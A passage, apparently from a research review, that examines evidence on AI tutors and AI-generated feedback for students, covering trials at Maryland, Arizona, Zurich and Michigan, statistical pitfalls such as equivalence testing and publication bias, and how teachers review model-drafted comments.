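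Readers can also miss correct information in long replies. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied how models respond to questions on academic subjects that contain a factual error. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of them challenged the error. People then read such replies and rated whether the false statement was accurate. When the reply challenged the statement only indirectly, English and German speakers marked the statement as inaccurate in about 29% of ratings. An explicit refutation raised this to 47% for English speakers and 44% for German speakers.

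Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only replies that combined agreement with an indirect challenge changed beliefs significantly. The reason is unclear, but the result suggests caution about using one style of correction for students from every background. For English and German speakers, at least, a comment on the bracket error should open with the correction, such as "Line 1 is wrong: the 3 has to multiply the 2 as well." A friendly paragraph about the student's progress can follow if needed.

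Working alone before consulting AI may also help, since Walker and colleagues report that this can temper students' trust in AI. A student who already has an answer can compare it with the model's and notice any difference.

### A university tutor that few students used

A trial at the University of Maryland is the best-known evidence that an AI tutor can harm a whole class. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomised within each group. Half of the instructors added the university's Virtual Study Assistant to their course site, and the other half taught without it. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, answered questions by searching course materials the instructor had selected. It gave direct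 answers by default, but instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards the answer.

Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. It also lowered page views on the course site by 0.37 SD, days active there by 0.51 SD and recorded participation in activities such as quizzes and discussions by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college as for other students.

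Across all courses, the estimated loss in grades was 0.29 SD, which did not meet the usual standard for statistical significance (p < 0.10). The abstract of the original working paper of October 2026, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, omitted this weaker estimate, but the later version includes it.

Within weeks, the education professor Brendan Bartanen published a detailed objection, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026). He praises the researchers for running a randomised experiment in real courses but considers many of their main claims unsupported or wrong. His main point is that hardly anybody used the assistant. Only about 15% of the students with access ever tried it, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses, and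 only two instructors ended the term in tutoring mode. He would expect so little use to have no measurable effect, and he finds large negative effects hard to believe.

A short calculation supports him. If access affects only the students who use the tool, then

average effect of access = share who use it × effect on users

If the 0.29 SD drop across all courses came only from the 15% of students who used the assistant, their grades would have fallen by about 1.9 SD. That would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, in many cases after one session with a chatbot. For participation, the drop of about 0.90 SD would imply an absurd effect of −6 SD on users. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* also states that the findings held for students who had access to the assistant but did not use it, so what the assistant told students did not cause the drop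 in grades.

Access could still have done harm in other ways. Instructors who switched on the assistant may have set fewer online activities or answered fewer questions. Students may have taken its availability as permission to use ChatGPT for coursework, and Liu and colleagues cite the wider availability of AI as part of the explanation. In their survey, users of the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say that they asked instructors fewer questions. But users asking fewer questions can't explain a loss among non-users, and students who choose a chatbot may already have preferred not to ask instructors.

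The other possibility is chance, which is a bigger threat here than 2,379 students might suggest. The researchers drew lots for instructors, so all of an instructor's students went into the same group. If a few strict graders happened to land in the AI group, grades there would be lower whatever the software did. For two groups of equal size, the standard error of the difference, in SD, is roughly

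SE = √{(2/k) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]}

Here k is the number of instructors in each group (15), m is the number of students per instructor (about 79) and ρ is the share of the variation in grades that lies between instructors. If instructors made no difference to grades, ρ would be 0 and the 95% margin of error would be about 0.08 SD. If ρ is 0.1, the margin is about 0.25 SD, and if ρ is 0.2, it is about 0.34 SD, which is larger than the estimated loss across all courses. Comparing instructors of similar courses should reduce these margins somewhat. Restricting the analysis to sections of the same course removes differences between courses but leaves fewer instructors.

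Both main outcomes depend heavily on the instructor. Instructors decide the grades, and the number of quizzes and discussions they put online limits how much participation the site can record. A common exam graded by someone who did not know which sections had the assistant would have been much better evidence.

With thirty instructors, the trial is big enough to make a large benefit from simply switching on a chatbot unlikely, but too small to establish that doing so lowers student performance by a third of a standard deviation. The evidence for a difference between first-generation and other students is weaker still. The trial also provides little evidence about feedback, because only 0.7% of requests to the assistant asked for comments on the student's own work. About 74% sought information, explanations or solutions, and 11% concerned practice or test preparation.

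*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, as saying, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The wider rollout is on hold, and the university advises instructors who use the assistant to treat it as a structured supplement to their course materials and office hours.

### Assigned practice in Arizona

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied a tool that many more students used. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the introduction of Goblins, a mathematics practice website, to about 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems and decided who should do them. An AI tutor helped with each step by text, speech or drawings on a shared whiteboard.

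Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year. These students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end mathematics test than similar students who had used Goblins less or not at all. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, equates this with three extra months of learning, but that conversion makes a small difference sound large.

Use most likely differed because teachers in Arizona assigned the work, while students in Maryland had to choose to open the assistant. Even so, two problems a week is very little. Only 6% of the students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, close to researchers' often-quoted figure of 5% of students who use educational software as much as its makers recommend.

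Goblins also appeared to reach some English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Liu suspects this was because students could speak to the tutor, which appeared as a cartoon version of their own teacher and understood Spanish and six other languages. Barshay gives no usage rates or test results for either group, so it is unknown whether these students used Goblins, or gained from it, as much as their classmates did.

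The tutor may not have caused the 0.11 SD difference, because students were not randomly assigned to use Goblins. Those who completed 50 problems may have been keener on mathematics or had better-organised teachers. The figure could also understate the tutor's effect, since Deer Valley encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial. To test the effect of feedback, the trial should give both groups the same assigned problems and only one group the AI tutor.

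## Effects on learning

In research on AI feedback, the revised essays at Twente measure whether students improved a piece of work, while the year-end mathematics test in Arizona measures how well they perform later. A student who follows a comment and replaces 3x + 2 = 18 with 3x + 6 = 18 has produced better work, but may still expand 5(x + 1) incorrectly a month later. Far fewer researchers have tested this later performance.

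### Three outcomes

Most studies measure one of the outcomes in the table, and summaries of the research often report all of them as "learning".

| Outcome | In the bracket example | What could produce it without learning |
|---|---|---|
| A better revision | The student corrects line 1 | Copying the correction from the comment |
| A better new piece of work | The student solves 5(x + 1) = 20 in the next homework | Using the AI tool again, or imitating the last exercise |
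| A better unaided test later | The student expands brackets correctly two weeks later, without the tool | Very little, if chance decided who got the feedback |

Revisions are the easiest outcome to study because students hand them in within days. Delayed tests are harder because students have to come back to take them, and some do not.

Feedback that improves one outcome may not improve another. Walker and colleagues report that students in the Michigan trial, where teaching assistants edited a model's suggestions, wrote better revisions but did not score significantly higher on a later test.

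Using AI can also help students more after they lose access to it than while they have it. Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, using either generative AI or traditional resources. Essay quality changed little while students had AI. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, those who had used AI wrote with better style and relevance and knew more about the topic. These delayed gains were larger among students who had mainly asked for explanations. Students who had mainly let the AI write the text produced better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they lost access. The comparison between these groups is only suggestive because students chose how to use the AI. The trial also tested a chatbot rather than comments on finished work.

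### AI comments against human comments

In a study summarised by Walker and colleagues, Meyer and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few comparisons in ordinary schools. In Germany, 391 students in grades 10 and 11 drafted essays in English and received comments from either a teacher or GPT-4. Some GPT-4 comments arrived immediately and others after the same delay as the teachers' comments, so the researchers could separate the effect of speed from that of the source.

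Speed is the most obvious advantage of a model over a busy teacher. In this study, students who got AI comments immediately found them more useful and motivating, but they did not revise for longer or change more of the text. The quality of the revisions and of the students' next piece of writing did not differ significantly between the groups.

Teachers did better in a smaller trial at the University of Zurich. Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher, peer, or AI?*, studied 90 bachelor's students who analysed a fictitious school evaluation, proposed improvements and discussed the limits of their proposals. The researchers randomly assigned each student to receive comments from a teacher, a fellow student or a custom version of GPT-4 with access to the lecture slides, readings and marking criteria. All the comments followed the same template and arrived after seven days, and nobody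 told the students who or what had written them.

The researchers had every student comment on another student's work before receiving any feedback, because students can learn from writing feedback and the peer group would otherwise have had an unfair advantage. Four coders then judged the original and revised assignments.

Teacher feedback led to the largest improvements in argumentation and in formal quality, such as correct referencing. GPT-4's feedback led to the smallest improvement overall. But students found the teachers' comments less fair and harder to accept, and were less willing to revise after reading them. The students did not know the source of the feedback, so a bias in favour of AI can't explain this. Perhaps the teachers were more critical, or asked for changes that took more work.

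With about 30 students in each group, the estimates are imprecise. The coders agreed less on the accuracy of the content (a kappa of 0.53) than on argumentation (0.65) or formal quality (0.77), so the trial is least informative about whether students got the subject matter right. Because it measured revisions, it does not show whether a student who fixed the referencing in one assignment would avoid the same mistakes in the next.

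The Zurich teachers had about half an hour for each submission. At that rate, a class of thirty would take 15 hours, which few school teachers could spare for one assignment. For many schools, the realistic alternative to an AI comment is a short remark or nothing, and AI comments compare better with that. In an earlier trial by Meyer and colleagues with 459 German tenth-graders, students who got comments from GPT-3.5 revised their essays more than students who got none, and were more motivated. Schools could therefore reasonably reach different decisions from the same evidence, depending on whether they have time for expert comments.

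In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, whose slide-based system is described in the opening section, the educator feedback was also a weaker comparison than the paper's title suggests. It was a fixed set of comments, 985 words in total, that experienced educators had written in advance for their normal teaching. Students who resubmitted an answer saw the same comment again, whereas students in the AI group got comments on their own answers. Both groups could open the complete set of slides.

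In one session of about an hour, the 197 American college students took a test, practised on 13 tasks and retook the test. Both groups improved, by 0.54 SD with the educators' comments and 0.76 SD with the AI's. After adjustment for first-test scores, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.34). The study had no group without feedback, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come from the slides, the practice or seeing the questions a second time.

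In a Brazilian trial by Ferman and colleagues (2021), about 19,000 students in 178 schools received automated feedback on their writing for a year, automated feedback plus comments from human graders, or neither. According to Walker and colleagues, the automated feedback raised essay scores and adding human graders did not raise them further, although students thought the feedback with human comments was better. The software predates ChatGPT, so the result is better evidence about regular feedback on writing than about current models.

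Kao and colleagues (2025) studied 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan who worked on inquiry tasks with ChatGPT's Study Mode, with feedback from classmates or with neither. The ChatGPT group scored highest on argumentation and critical thinking. In the Zurich trial, by contrast, comments from fellow students led to more improvement overall than comments from GPT-4. The results may differ partly because the Taiwanese students could discuss their ideas with the model, while the Zurich students received one written comment. Chance may also have contributed, since both trials had only about 30 students per group.

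### When a difference is not significant

The title of Zhao and colleagues' paper describes the learning from AI and educator feedback as "equivalent", but the paper's statistical test doesn't establish this. The test checks whether the data would be hard to explain if the true difference were zero, and a small or noisy study will often fail to find a difference that exists.

Suppose ten students get a teacher's comments, ten get a model's, and the teacher's group scores 0.3 SD higher. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to 1.2 SD, so the teacher's comments could be far better than the model's or considerably worse. The difference is not significant, but that doesn't show the two are equally effective, because almost any two treatments can show no significant difference when tested on very few people.

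To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If they choose 0.2 SD, the confidence interval for the difference, conventionally 90%, must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2 SD. A simple trial with two equal groups and no true difference needs about 860 students to have an 80% chance of meeting this requirement. Adjusting for scores on an earlier test reduces that number, but all three trials comparing AI with teacher feedback were much smaller.

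The published figures from Zhao and colleagues allow a rough check. Their test statistic was F = 0.91, with 87 students in one group and 110 in the other. The size of the difference, in standard deviations of the adjusted scores, is approximately

d = √F × √(1/87 + 1/110) = 0.95 × 0.143 = 0.14

The larger average gain in the AI group suggests that this difference favours AI. If so, the 90% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.37, so the AI comments are unlikely to have been worse than the fixed ones by as much as 0.2 SD, at least on an immediate test. The interval also extends well above 0.2, so the AI comments may have been noticeably better, and the result does not show that the two kinds of comment were equivalent. Knowing that AI comments are probably not much worse is still useful to a school that wants to save time.

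The German school trial calls for similar caution. If its 391 students were divided evenly among three groups, a comparison between any two groups would have a margin of error of about ±0.24 SD. The trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.15 SD, the size of the gain from adaptive exercises in Taipei.

### Two Cambridge studies of mathematics tutors

Two comparisons of AI and human mathematics tutors appeared under Cambridge's name within about a week of each other. Both favour the human tutors, so they are easy to confuse.

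Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026) reports that teaching mathematics with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), in the British teachers' magazine Tes, adds that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. The researchers also called the evidence for AI tutors "lacking", at a time when the government plans to provide them to disadvantaged pupils. The finding that AI tutoring was accurate but less effective fits the earlier findings on diagnosis, where models could mark an answer correctly without identifying what the student had misunderstood.

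The other study is an experiment by Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of the university's Faculty of Education, published in November in the *British Journal of Educational Technology*. *How can we… examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes the design. Students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college worked on eight mathematics questions, in two sets, meant to be too hard for them. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from a human teacher, a simplified version of Khan Academy's AI tutor Khanmigo, or the internet. The researchers were mainly interested in effort and persistence, so they let students decide how many questions to attempt.

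*研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese report by the news agency Xinhua on 东方财富网, compares students who worked with a teacher, an AI tutor or internet search. Each set of questions lasted 20 minutes. Both the teacher and the AI gave hints and withheld answers, and the internet group searched with AI features switched off. Students with a teacher solved the most questions and had the largest drop in perceived difficulty between the first set and the second. Students with the AI tutor reported significantly more effort on the second set than those with a teacher. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to take on hard problems afterwards, which depended mainly on how much they had liked challenges before.

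Students reported stress afterwards least often with the teacher (5.8%), more often with the AI tutor (19.2%) and most often with web search (32%). With 154 questionnaires, these percentages correspond to roughly 3, 10 and 16 students. The difference between the teacher and the AI tutor is therefore about seven students, which is close to what chance could produce.

The greater effort students reported with the AI tutor could be a good sign, and Ennion suggests that it helped them keep going. It could also mean that they had to work harder because the hints were less helpful. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the students who got layered hints also reported more mental effort, and they scored lower on the test. Students found the work easier with a person, and Downes (2026), in a commentary on *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, suggests that this may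 be because human tutors are better at motivating and challenging students, or because AI provides a different kind of support.

The students had help available while they solved these questions, so the experiment measured assisted performance, which is not one of the three outcomes in the table. A skilled teacher can help a student solve a hard problem that the student could not later solve alone. The experiment is good evidence that a teacher's help was more effective while students were working, over 40 minutes at one college. A test a week later could show a larger advantage for the teacher, or none.

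One-to-one teaching is also a very demanding standard, and most students who use an AI tutor would otherwise be working alone. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reports discouraging evidence on that second comparison from a large study, in which access to Khanmigo did not improve mathematics performance beyond practice on Khan Academy alone.

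### What pooling the studies adds

The meta-analysis *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students. The average difference in performance was 0.25 standard deviations in favour of AI feedback over human feedback, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.60. The true average could therefore be anything from a slight disadvantage for AI feedback to a large advantage.

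That interval has a margin of error of about ±0.36 SD, six times the roughly ±0.06 SD expected if all 4,813 students had taken part in one simple trial with two equal groups. Too few students can't be the main reason for the difference, so the results must vary greatly from study to study. This variation is unsurprising because "AI feedback" covers both old essay scorers and chatbots, and "human feedback" covers both a classmate's remark and half an hour of a lecturer's time. Even if a school knew the exact average, it would not know what to expect from a particular tool.

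Older research on automated feedback found an average gain in writing of 0.55 standard deviations, mostly from software built before ChatGPT. A 2026 meta-analysis of writing feedback found no significant effect of feedback from ChatGPT. It also found that second-language writers gained the most from automated feedback.

Both results are uncertain. The average effect for ChatGPT may be non-significant because the studies were few and varied, and it doesn't show that the older software was better. The finding on second-language writers comes from comparing separate studies of first-language and second-language writers. Studies of language learners may use different tests, such as ones that reward fewer grammatical errors, which automated tools are good at finding. First-language writers might have gained just as much on the same tests. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups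 the same feedback and the same test in one trial.

### Studies that nobody publishes

Researchers are more likely to write up a study that found a benefit, and journals are more likely to accept it. This publication bias makes the average effect in meta-analyses too high, and more data will not fix it.

Suppose ten teams test the same feedback tool, each with 50 students, and the results average 0.10 SD:

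−0.40, −0.25, −0.10, 0.00, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60

This much variation is normal for such small trials even if the tool works equally well everywhere. Now suppose that all four results of 0.25 or more appear in journals, but only two of the six weaker ones do, −0.25 and 0.05. A meta-analyst who finds these six papers calculates an average of

(0.25 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.60 − 0.25 + 0.05) / 6 = 0.23

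This is more than twice the average of all ten trials, although every team reported its result honestly.

If the analyst knew that only a third of the weaker results reached print, each published one could count three times, to stand in for the two that are missing:

[1.55 + 3 × (−0.25 + 0.05)] / 10 = 0.10

Selection models correct the average effect for unpublished studies. They would give the right average if the publication rate were known, but the analyst has to estimate it from the published results, for example from a suspicious shortage of studies that just missed significance. Another method compares small studies with large ones. A large trial costs so much that its researchers will usually publish whatever they find, so if small studies report much bigger effects, publication bias is a likely reason. But small studies may also have had more intensive support or better-matched tests,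 in which case the correction would remove some of a real effect. Different methods can give quite different answers for the same data, so a corrected estimate is still uncertain.

The largest trials of AI support for students are the least likely to have gone unpublished, so they are a useful check on the results of small studies. The Turkish messages reached thousands of undergraduates but had no significant effect on final exam scores, and the NUMI tutor in Tennessee produced no overall gain a week later. The Brazilian trial did find better essays. In Sierra Leone, where 1,423 pupils took part, Walker and colleagues report a gain of 0.258 SD after eight weeks in which teachers built Google's Gemini into half of their mathematics lessons. That programme changed the lessons as well as the feedback, with pupils working in pairs on goals their teachers had set. These large trials are consistent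 with real benefits, but they give no reason to expect the gains of half a standard deviation or more that small studies sometimes report.

### Students can enjoy feedback without learning more

The Stanford review by Walker and colleagues covers 52 causal studies of generative AI in education, up from 20 in the previous edition in March 2026. Most are randomised trials, and the rest use carefully chosen comparison groups. Only 32 of the 201 candidate studies published between October 2025 and June 2026 met the standard for inclusion. Most of the studies in the review are preprints, which researchers can post without a journal's approval. This probably reduces publication bias, but results that nobody wrote up are still missing.

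The review covers tutors, chatbots and tools for teachers as well as feedback on students' work. One of its clearest findings is that students often report a better experience with AI even when they have learned no more. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, for instance, students rated their mental effort at 6.2 out of 10 with the AI's comments and 7.2 with the educators' comments.

Students sometimes prefer the study method that teaches them less. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England study two texts with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, by taking notes, or with both. Pupils who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. They still preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more. Taneja and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of studying cell division. Participants found a text-only AI easier and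 more engaging than searching a textbook, but those who used it scored lowest of the three groups.

The Zurich students made the reverse mistake when they disliked the teachers' comments that improved their work most. Notes and critical comments both require effort, and people may take that effort as a sign that something is going badly. A school that chooses a feedback tool by student survey could therefore choose the one that requires the least effort. Enjoyment still has some value, because students won't use a tool they can't stand, but the survey should accompany a test.

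### How long the gains last

Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown lasting learning gains from generative AI. The follow-up tests they found with positive results took place three days to a week after the lesson. A week is long enough to rule out short-term recall, but a course usually requires students to remember material for months.

By contrast, students who used AI scored lower in the new study with the longest follow-up. Barcaui (2025) had 85 Brazilian business students prepare a presentation with either ChatGPT or traditional resources, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group had spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours in the other group, which may explain the difference in scores. The ChatGPT group also had no guidance on how to use it, and used it to produce work rather than to get comments on it.

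Two studies by Schechter and colleagues (2025) used official tests, so their results are closer to what schools want to know. They followed American sixth-graders whose teachers used Coursemojo, a tool that asks questions about the class reading, guides pupils' writing and comments on it. In one study, with 2,045 pupils in 12 schools, Coursemojo users scored about eight points higher on Tennessee's state English test. In the other, with 2,771 pupils in 13 schools, they scored 10.5 points higher on a different state test but no better on a widely used commercial one.

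Neither study randomly assigned pupils, so the tool may not have caused the gains, as with Goblins in Arizona. The second study's conflicting results also make it harder to attribute its gain to a general improvement in reading and writing.

### Who gains, and what this means for differentiated instruction

An average effect can hide large differences between students. If half of a class gains 0.3 SD from AI feedback and the other half loses 0.1 SD, the average is a gain of 0.1 SD, but a teacher who gives the tool to everyone harms half of the class. For differentiated instruction, how the effect varies between students matters more than the average.

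Walker and colleagues find little evidence on which students benefit most, or on whether AI narrows or widens existing gaps. The few results conflict. Beginners gained most from the adaptive exercises in Taipei, while stronger pupils gained most from the lessons in Sierra Leone. Prior knowledge made no difference in the American trial by Anand and Idan (2026), but undergraduates who were better at prompting AI and checking its output learned more from ChatGPT. In Zurich, Weidlich and colleagues found that students with a more productive attitude to feedback argued better after comments from a teacher, but the groups were small.

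Part of the reason is statistical. In a simple trial with N students in two equal groups, the standard error of the average effect is about 2/√N standard deviations. To find out whether beginners gain more than advanced students, researchers estimate the effect in each half of the sample and subtract one from the other, which doubles the standard error to about 4/√N. With 400 students, the margin of error is ±0.20 SD for the average effect but ±0.39 for the difference between halves. Reducing the second margin to ±0.20 would take 1,600 students. Studying groups that make up a small share of a class, such as students with a particular disability, requires many more.

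Advertisements for AI tutors tend to conflate two claims. The first is that struggling students gain more from AI feedback than their classmates do. This could be true even of a tool that gives the same comment to every student who gives the same answer, because struggling students have more errors to correct. The second claim, on which differentiated instruction depends, is that students learn more when feedback takes account of their knowledge and needs.

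Hardly any trials have compared adapted comments with unadapted ones from an equally good model. Schools therefore can't yet cite test results as evidence that adapted comments meet students' different needs, however individual the comments look.

A trial registered for British classrooms should provide more direct evidence. Brazão (2026), in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, plans to compare two AI tutors, only one of which will receive each pupil's past results, earlier misconceptions and position in the curriculum. Another group will have expert human tutors. The main outcome is a standardised mathematics test that pupils take before and after the programme. If pupils do clearly better with the tutor that has their history, that will show the history helps. If the two AI tutors get similar results, schools can conclude that the history adds little only if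 the confidence interval is narrow. A wide interval would mean the trial was too small to tell.

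## Teacher review and other checks

Until trials settle these questions, schools that use AI feedback can have a teacher check it. The check helps more if the teacher sees the student's working as well as the comment. For example, a teacher who sees the working can confirm the comment "Line 1 is wrong: the 3 has to multiply the 2 as well" in seconds, but without the working can't tell whether the student wrote 3x + 2 or 3x + 6.

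### Four levels of human involvement

Human involvement is greatest when a teacher edits the model's draft comments while looking at the student's work. In a live chat, a tutor can approve or change each message before the student sees it. A teacher can also let comments go straight to students and read a summary of the class's mistakes. If nobody reviews the feedback, the only checks are the student's own judgement and any automatic ones, such as software that tests each line of an equation.

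| Arrangement | What a person can catch | What is likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher edits each draft | False alarms, wrong diagnoses, unsuitable wording, answers given away | Missed errors that the teacher also overlooks |
| Tutor approves each chat message | The same, and questions that continue after a student has lost patience | Mistakes that a tutor with several chats has no time to notice |
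| Teacher reads a class summary | A mistake repeated in many comments, such as rejecting a valid method | A wrong comment to one student, or a rare misconception |
| Nobody looks | Whatever the student notices | Any convincing error |

Bias linked to a student's identity can survive even careful editing, because it may not show in any single comment.

### Editing drafts

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on editing, from a trial in an economics course at the University of Michigan. In the trial, 11 teaching assistants used a system called FeedbackWriter to comment on essays by 354 students. For each criterion in the rubric, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the criterion and drafted a comment. The comment box stayed empty until the teaching assistant inserted this draft, chose a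 comment from earlier semesters or wrote a new one. The researchers randomly chose which teaching assistants had the AI suggestions for the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second.

Assistants with AI suggestions wrote an average of 10.5 comments on each first draft in the first assignment and 15.1 in the second, compared with 6.6 and 7.5 for assistants without them. Between drafts, average essay scores rose from 47% to 69% with AI suggestions and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjustment for the first draft and other differences, the AI group's final drafts scored about five percentage points higher, an effect size of 0.5.

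GPT-4o also scored the essays, with the same method it had used to judge them for the assistants. If it misapplied a criterion, students who followed its comments could gain marks by meeting the misapplied version. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 84.6% of its judgements, so the scores are informative, but marks gained this way could still explain part of the gain.

Students could take the later test for extra credit the day after the final draft was due, and people graded it without knowing which feedback each student had received. Students averaged 59% with AI suggestions and 56% without. The adjusted difference, which held the quality of the final draft constant, was −0.7 points and not significant. This adjustment could hide a benefit that came from writing a better revision, but that benefit would be tiny. Each extra point on the final draft went with 0.09 points on the test,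 so a draft that was five points better would add less than half a point. Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gave students too little practice with each idea.

The assistants reversed 11.3% of GPT-4o's judgements. When the model was too strict, they could easily overrule it by finding the passage that met the criterion. Undeserved approval was harder to notice. For example, the model often accepted "substitutes" where the course required "substitutes in consumption", and an assistant who trusted the approval might not look again. Review therefore protects students less from false reassurance than from overly strict feedback, and false reassurance is the main risk for students who make many mistakes.

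A developer can compensate by making the checker stricter. Suppose the stricter version of the invented checker catches 95% of wrong steps and accepts 90% of right ones, and a teacher then removes 80% of the false alarms and notices 20% of the missed errors. Per 1,000 steps, the stronger student is left with 18 false criticisms, down from 45 with the original checker and no review. The weaker student is left with 20 uncorrected wrong steps, down from 50. Both students are better off, but the teacher has to remove 72 false criticisms per 1,000 steps from the stronger student's feedback.

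Editing can also correct a poor diagnosis of a student's mistake. When a student confused "demand" with "quantity demanded", or left out a whole concept, assistants sometimes replaced several of the model's comments with one about the underlying idea. They also added hints when a guiding question was so vague that the student might not see what was missing.

Clearer criteria seem to reduce the need for corrections. Assistants reversed an average of 4.7 judgements per first draft in the first assignment and 0.7 in the second, for which the researchers and instructors had made the rubric more explicit. The second assignment's criteria were also more straightforward, which may explain part of the drop.

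These assistants were unusually well prepared. All had earned top grades in the course and completed a semester of training in giving feedback, and those interviewed said they formed their own judgement before looking at the model's. No group in the trial received GPT-4o's comments unedited, so the trial doesn't show how much the editing contributed.

### Approving every message

A tutor in a live chat has much less time to think. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested teacher review in live chats with 165 students aged 13 to 15, who answered multiple-choice mathematics questions on Eedi's platform at five UK secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a pre-written hint after a mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor alone or LearnLM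 (a version based on Gemini 2.0 Flash) with a human tutor reviewing its messages. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, had instructions to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own.

Tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages unchanged or after changing only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. When they did step in, the most common reason was pace (44.3% of edits), as LearnLM tended to keep prompting students to explain after they had found the answer and wanted to move on. Another 33.6% of edits made the facts or context clearer, and 19.5% changed the tone.

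| Support after a mistake | Same question right on second attempt | First question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The result for the next topic is more interesting because students answered the question on it before getting any help. They did clearly better with supervised LearnLM than with the hints. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is less certain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The analysis covered only students who reached the next topic on the same day, so the trial did not measure lasting learning. The comparison with human tutors might also understate LearnLM's advantage, since some tutors said they had picked up new questions from it, and they could then use these when tutoring alone.

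After the trial, tutors checked the 926 LearnLM drafts that they had edited or replaced during it, and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. In one draft, LearnLM attributed the answer "certain" to a student, and the tutor changed it to "impossible". The researchers report an error rate of 0.1%, which is the five errors divided by all 3,617 drafts. The tutors did not check the other 2,691 drafts, which had gone to students unchanged, so five is the minimum number of errors.

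*Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, a research note from Stanford University's SCALE centre, says the results suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". The trial can't show this, because no student used LearnLM without a tutor. A typical chat contained about eight messages from LearnLM. If each message independently had a 76.4% chance of needing no real edit, only 12% of chats (0.764⁸) would have needed none. The true share was probably higher, because edits tend to cluster in difficult conversations. Even so, one edit can change everything the student and the model write afterwards.

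LearnLM also had an easier task than most chatbots. Its prompt gave the correct answer and explained the misconception behind the student's wrong choice, so the model did not have to diagnose the misconception. The prompt also included a sample reply reminding rude students that they were "speaking to a real person", which would be untrue without the human tutor.

### Drafts that teachers send unchanged

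Outside such trials, reviewers may be less thorough. The 1,349 drafts that Borchers and colleagues analysed came from Tutoria, a platform used largely in Brazil. Of the 117 teachers, 57 never edited a draft, while the most active tenth edited at least about two-thirds of theirs.

Edit counts alone can't show whether teachers agreed with a draft or accepted it without checking. A teacher who never edits may read every draft and agree with it. Many of the teachers had only a few drafts to review, and they had already marked the answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the model wrote its comment, so the comment was less likely to be wrong about this. But Borchers and colleagues warn that teachers may also accept drafts because they are short of time.

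When teachers did edit, they usually shortened the draft, from an average of 48 words to 41. The share of these drafts that gave detailed explanations or strategies fell from 60% to 48%. In the older feedback research, comments of this kind had the largest effects, so some edits may have removed the most useful part. But a busy student may be more likely to read a short comment. Nobody tested the students to find out which effect mattered more.

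Software could direct teachers to the drafts that need attention. Borchers and colleagues trained programs to predict from the draft alone whether a teacher would edit it. Given one edited and one unedited draft, the best program picked out the edited one about 75% of the time. However, the programs were trained on which drafts teachers changed, not on which drafts were wrong, so they will also miss mistakes that teachers regularly overlook.

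A school can test its own review more directly by slipping a few feedback drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many the teacher corrects. Someone else would have to stop any the teacher missed before they reached students.

### Class summaries

Some teachers would rather not send individual comments at all. No More Marking's *What kind of student feedback do teachers think is best?* reports that its teachers most often request an AI-generated summary of the feedback for a whole year group. No More Marking sells writing assessments, so its customers may not be typical, but such a summary could still be useful. It might show that twelve students multiply only the first term in a bracket and three ignore brackets altogether. The teacher could then plan different work for the two groups, which is closer to differentiated instruction than sending thirty comments the teacher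 never sees.

The plan is only as good as the diagnoses behind it, and a student with a rare error may get no suitable help. No More Marking acknowledges this problem and points out that teachers have always faced it when addressing a whole class.

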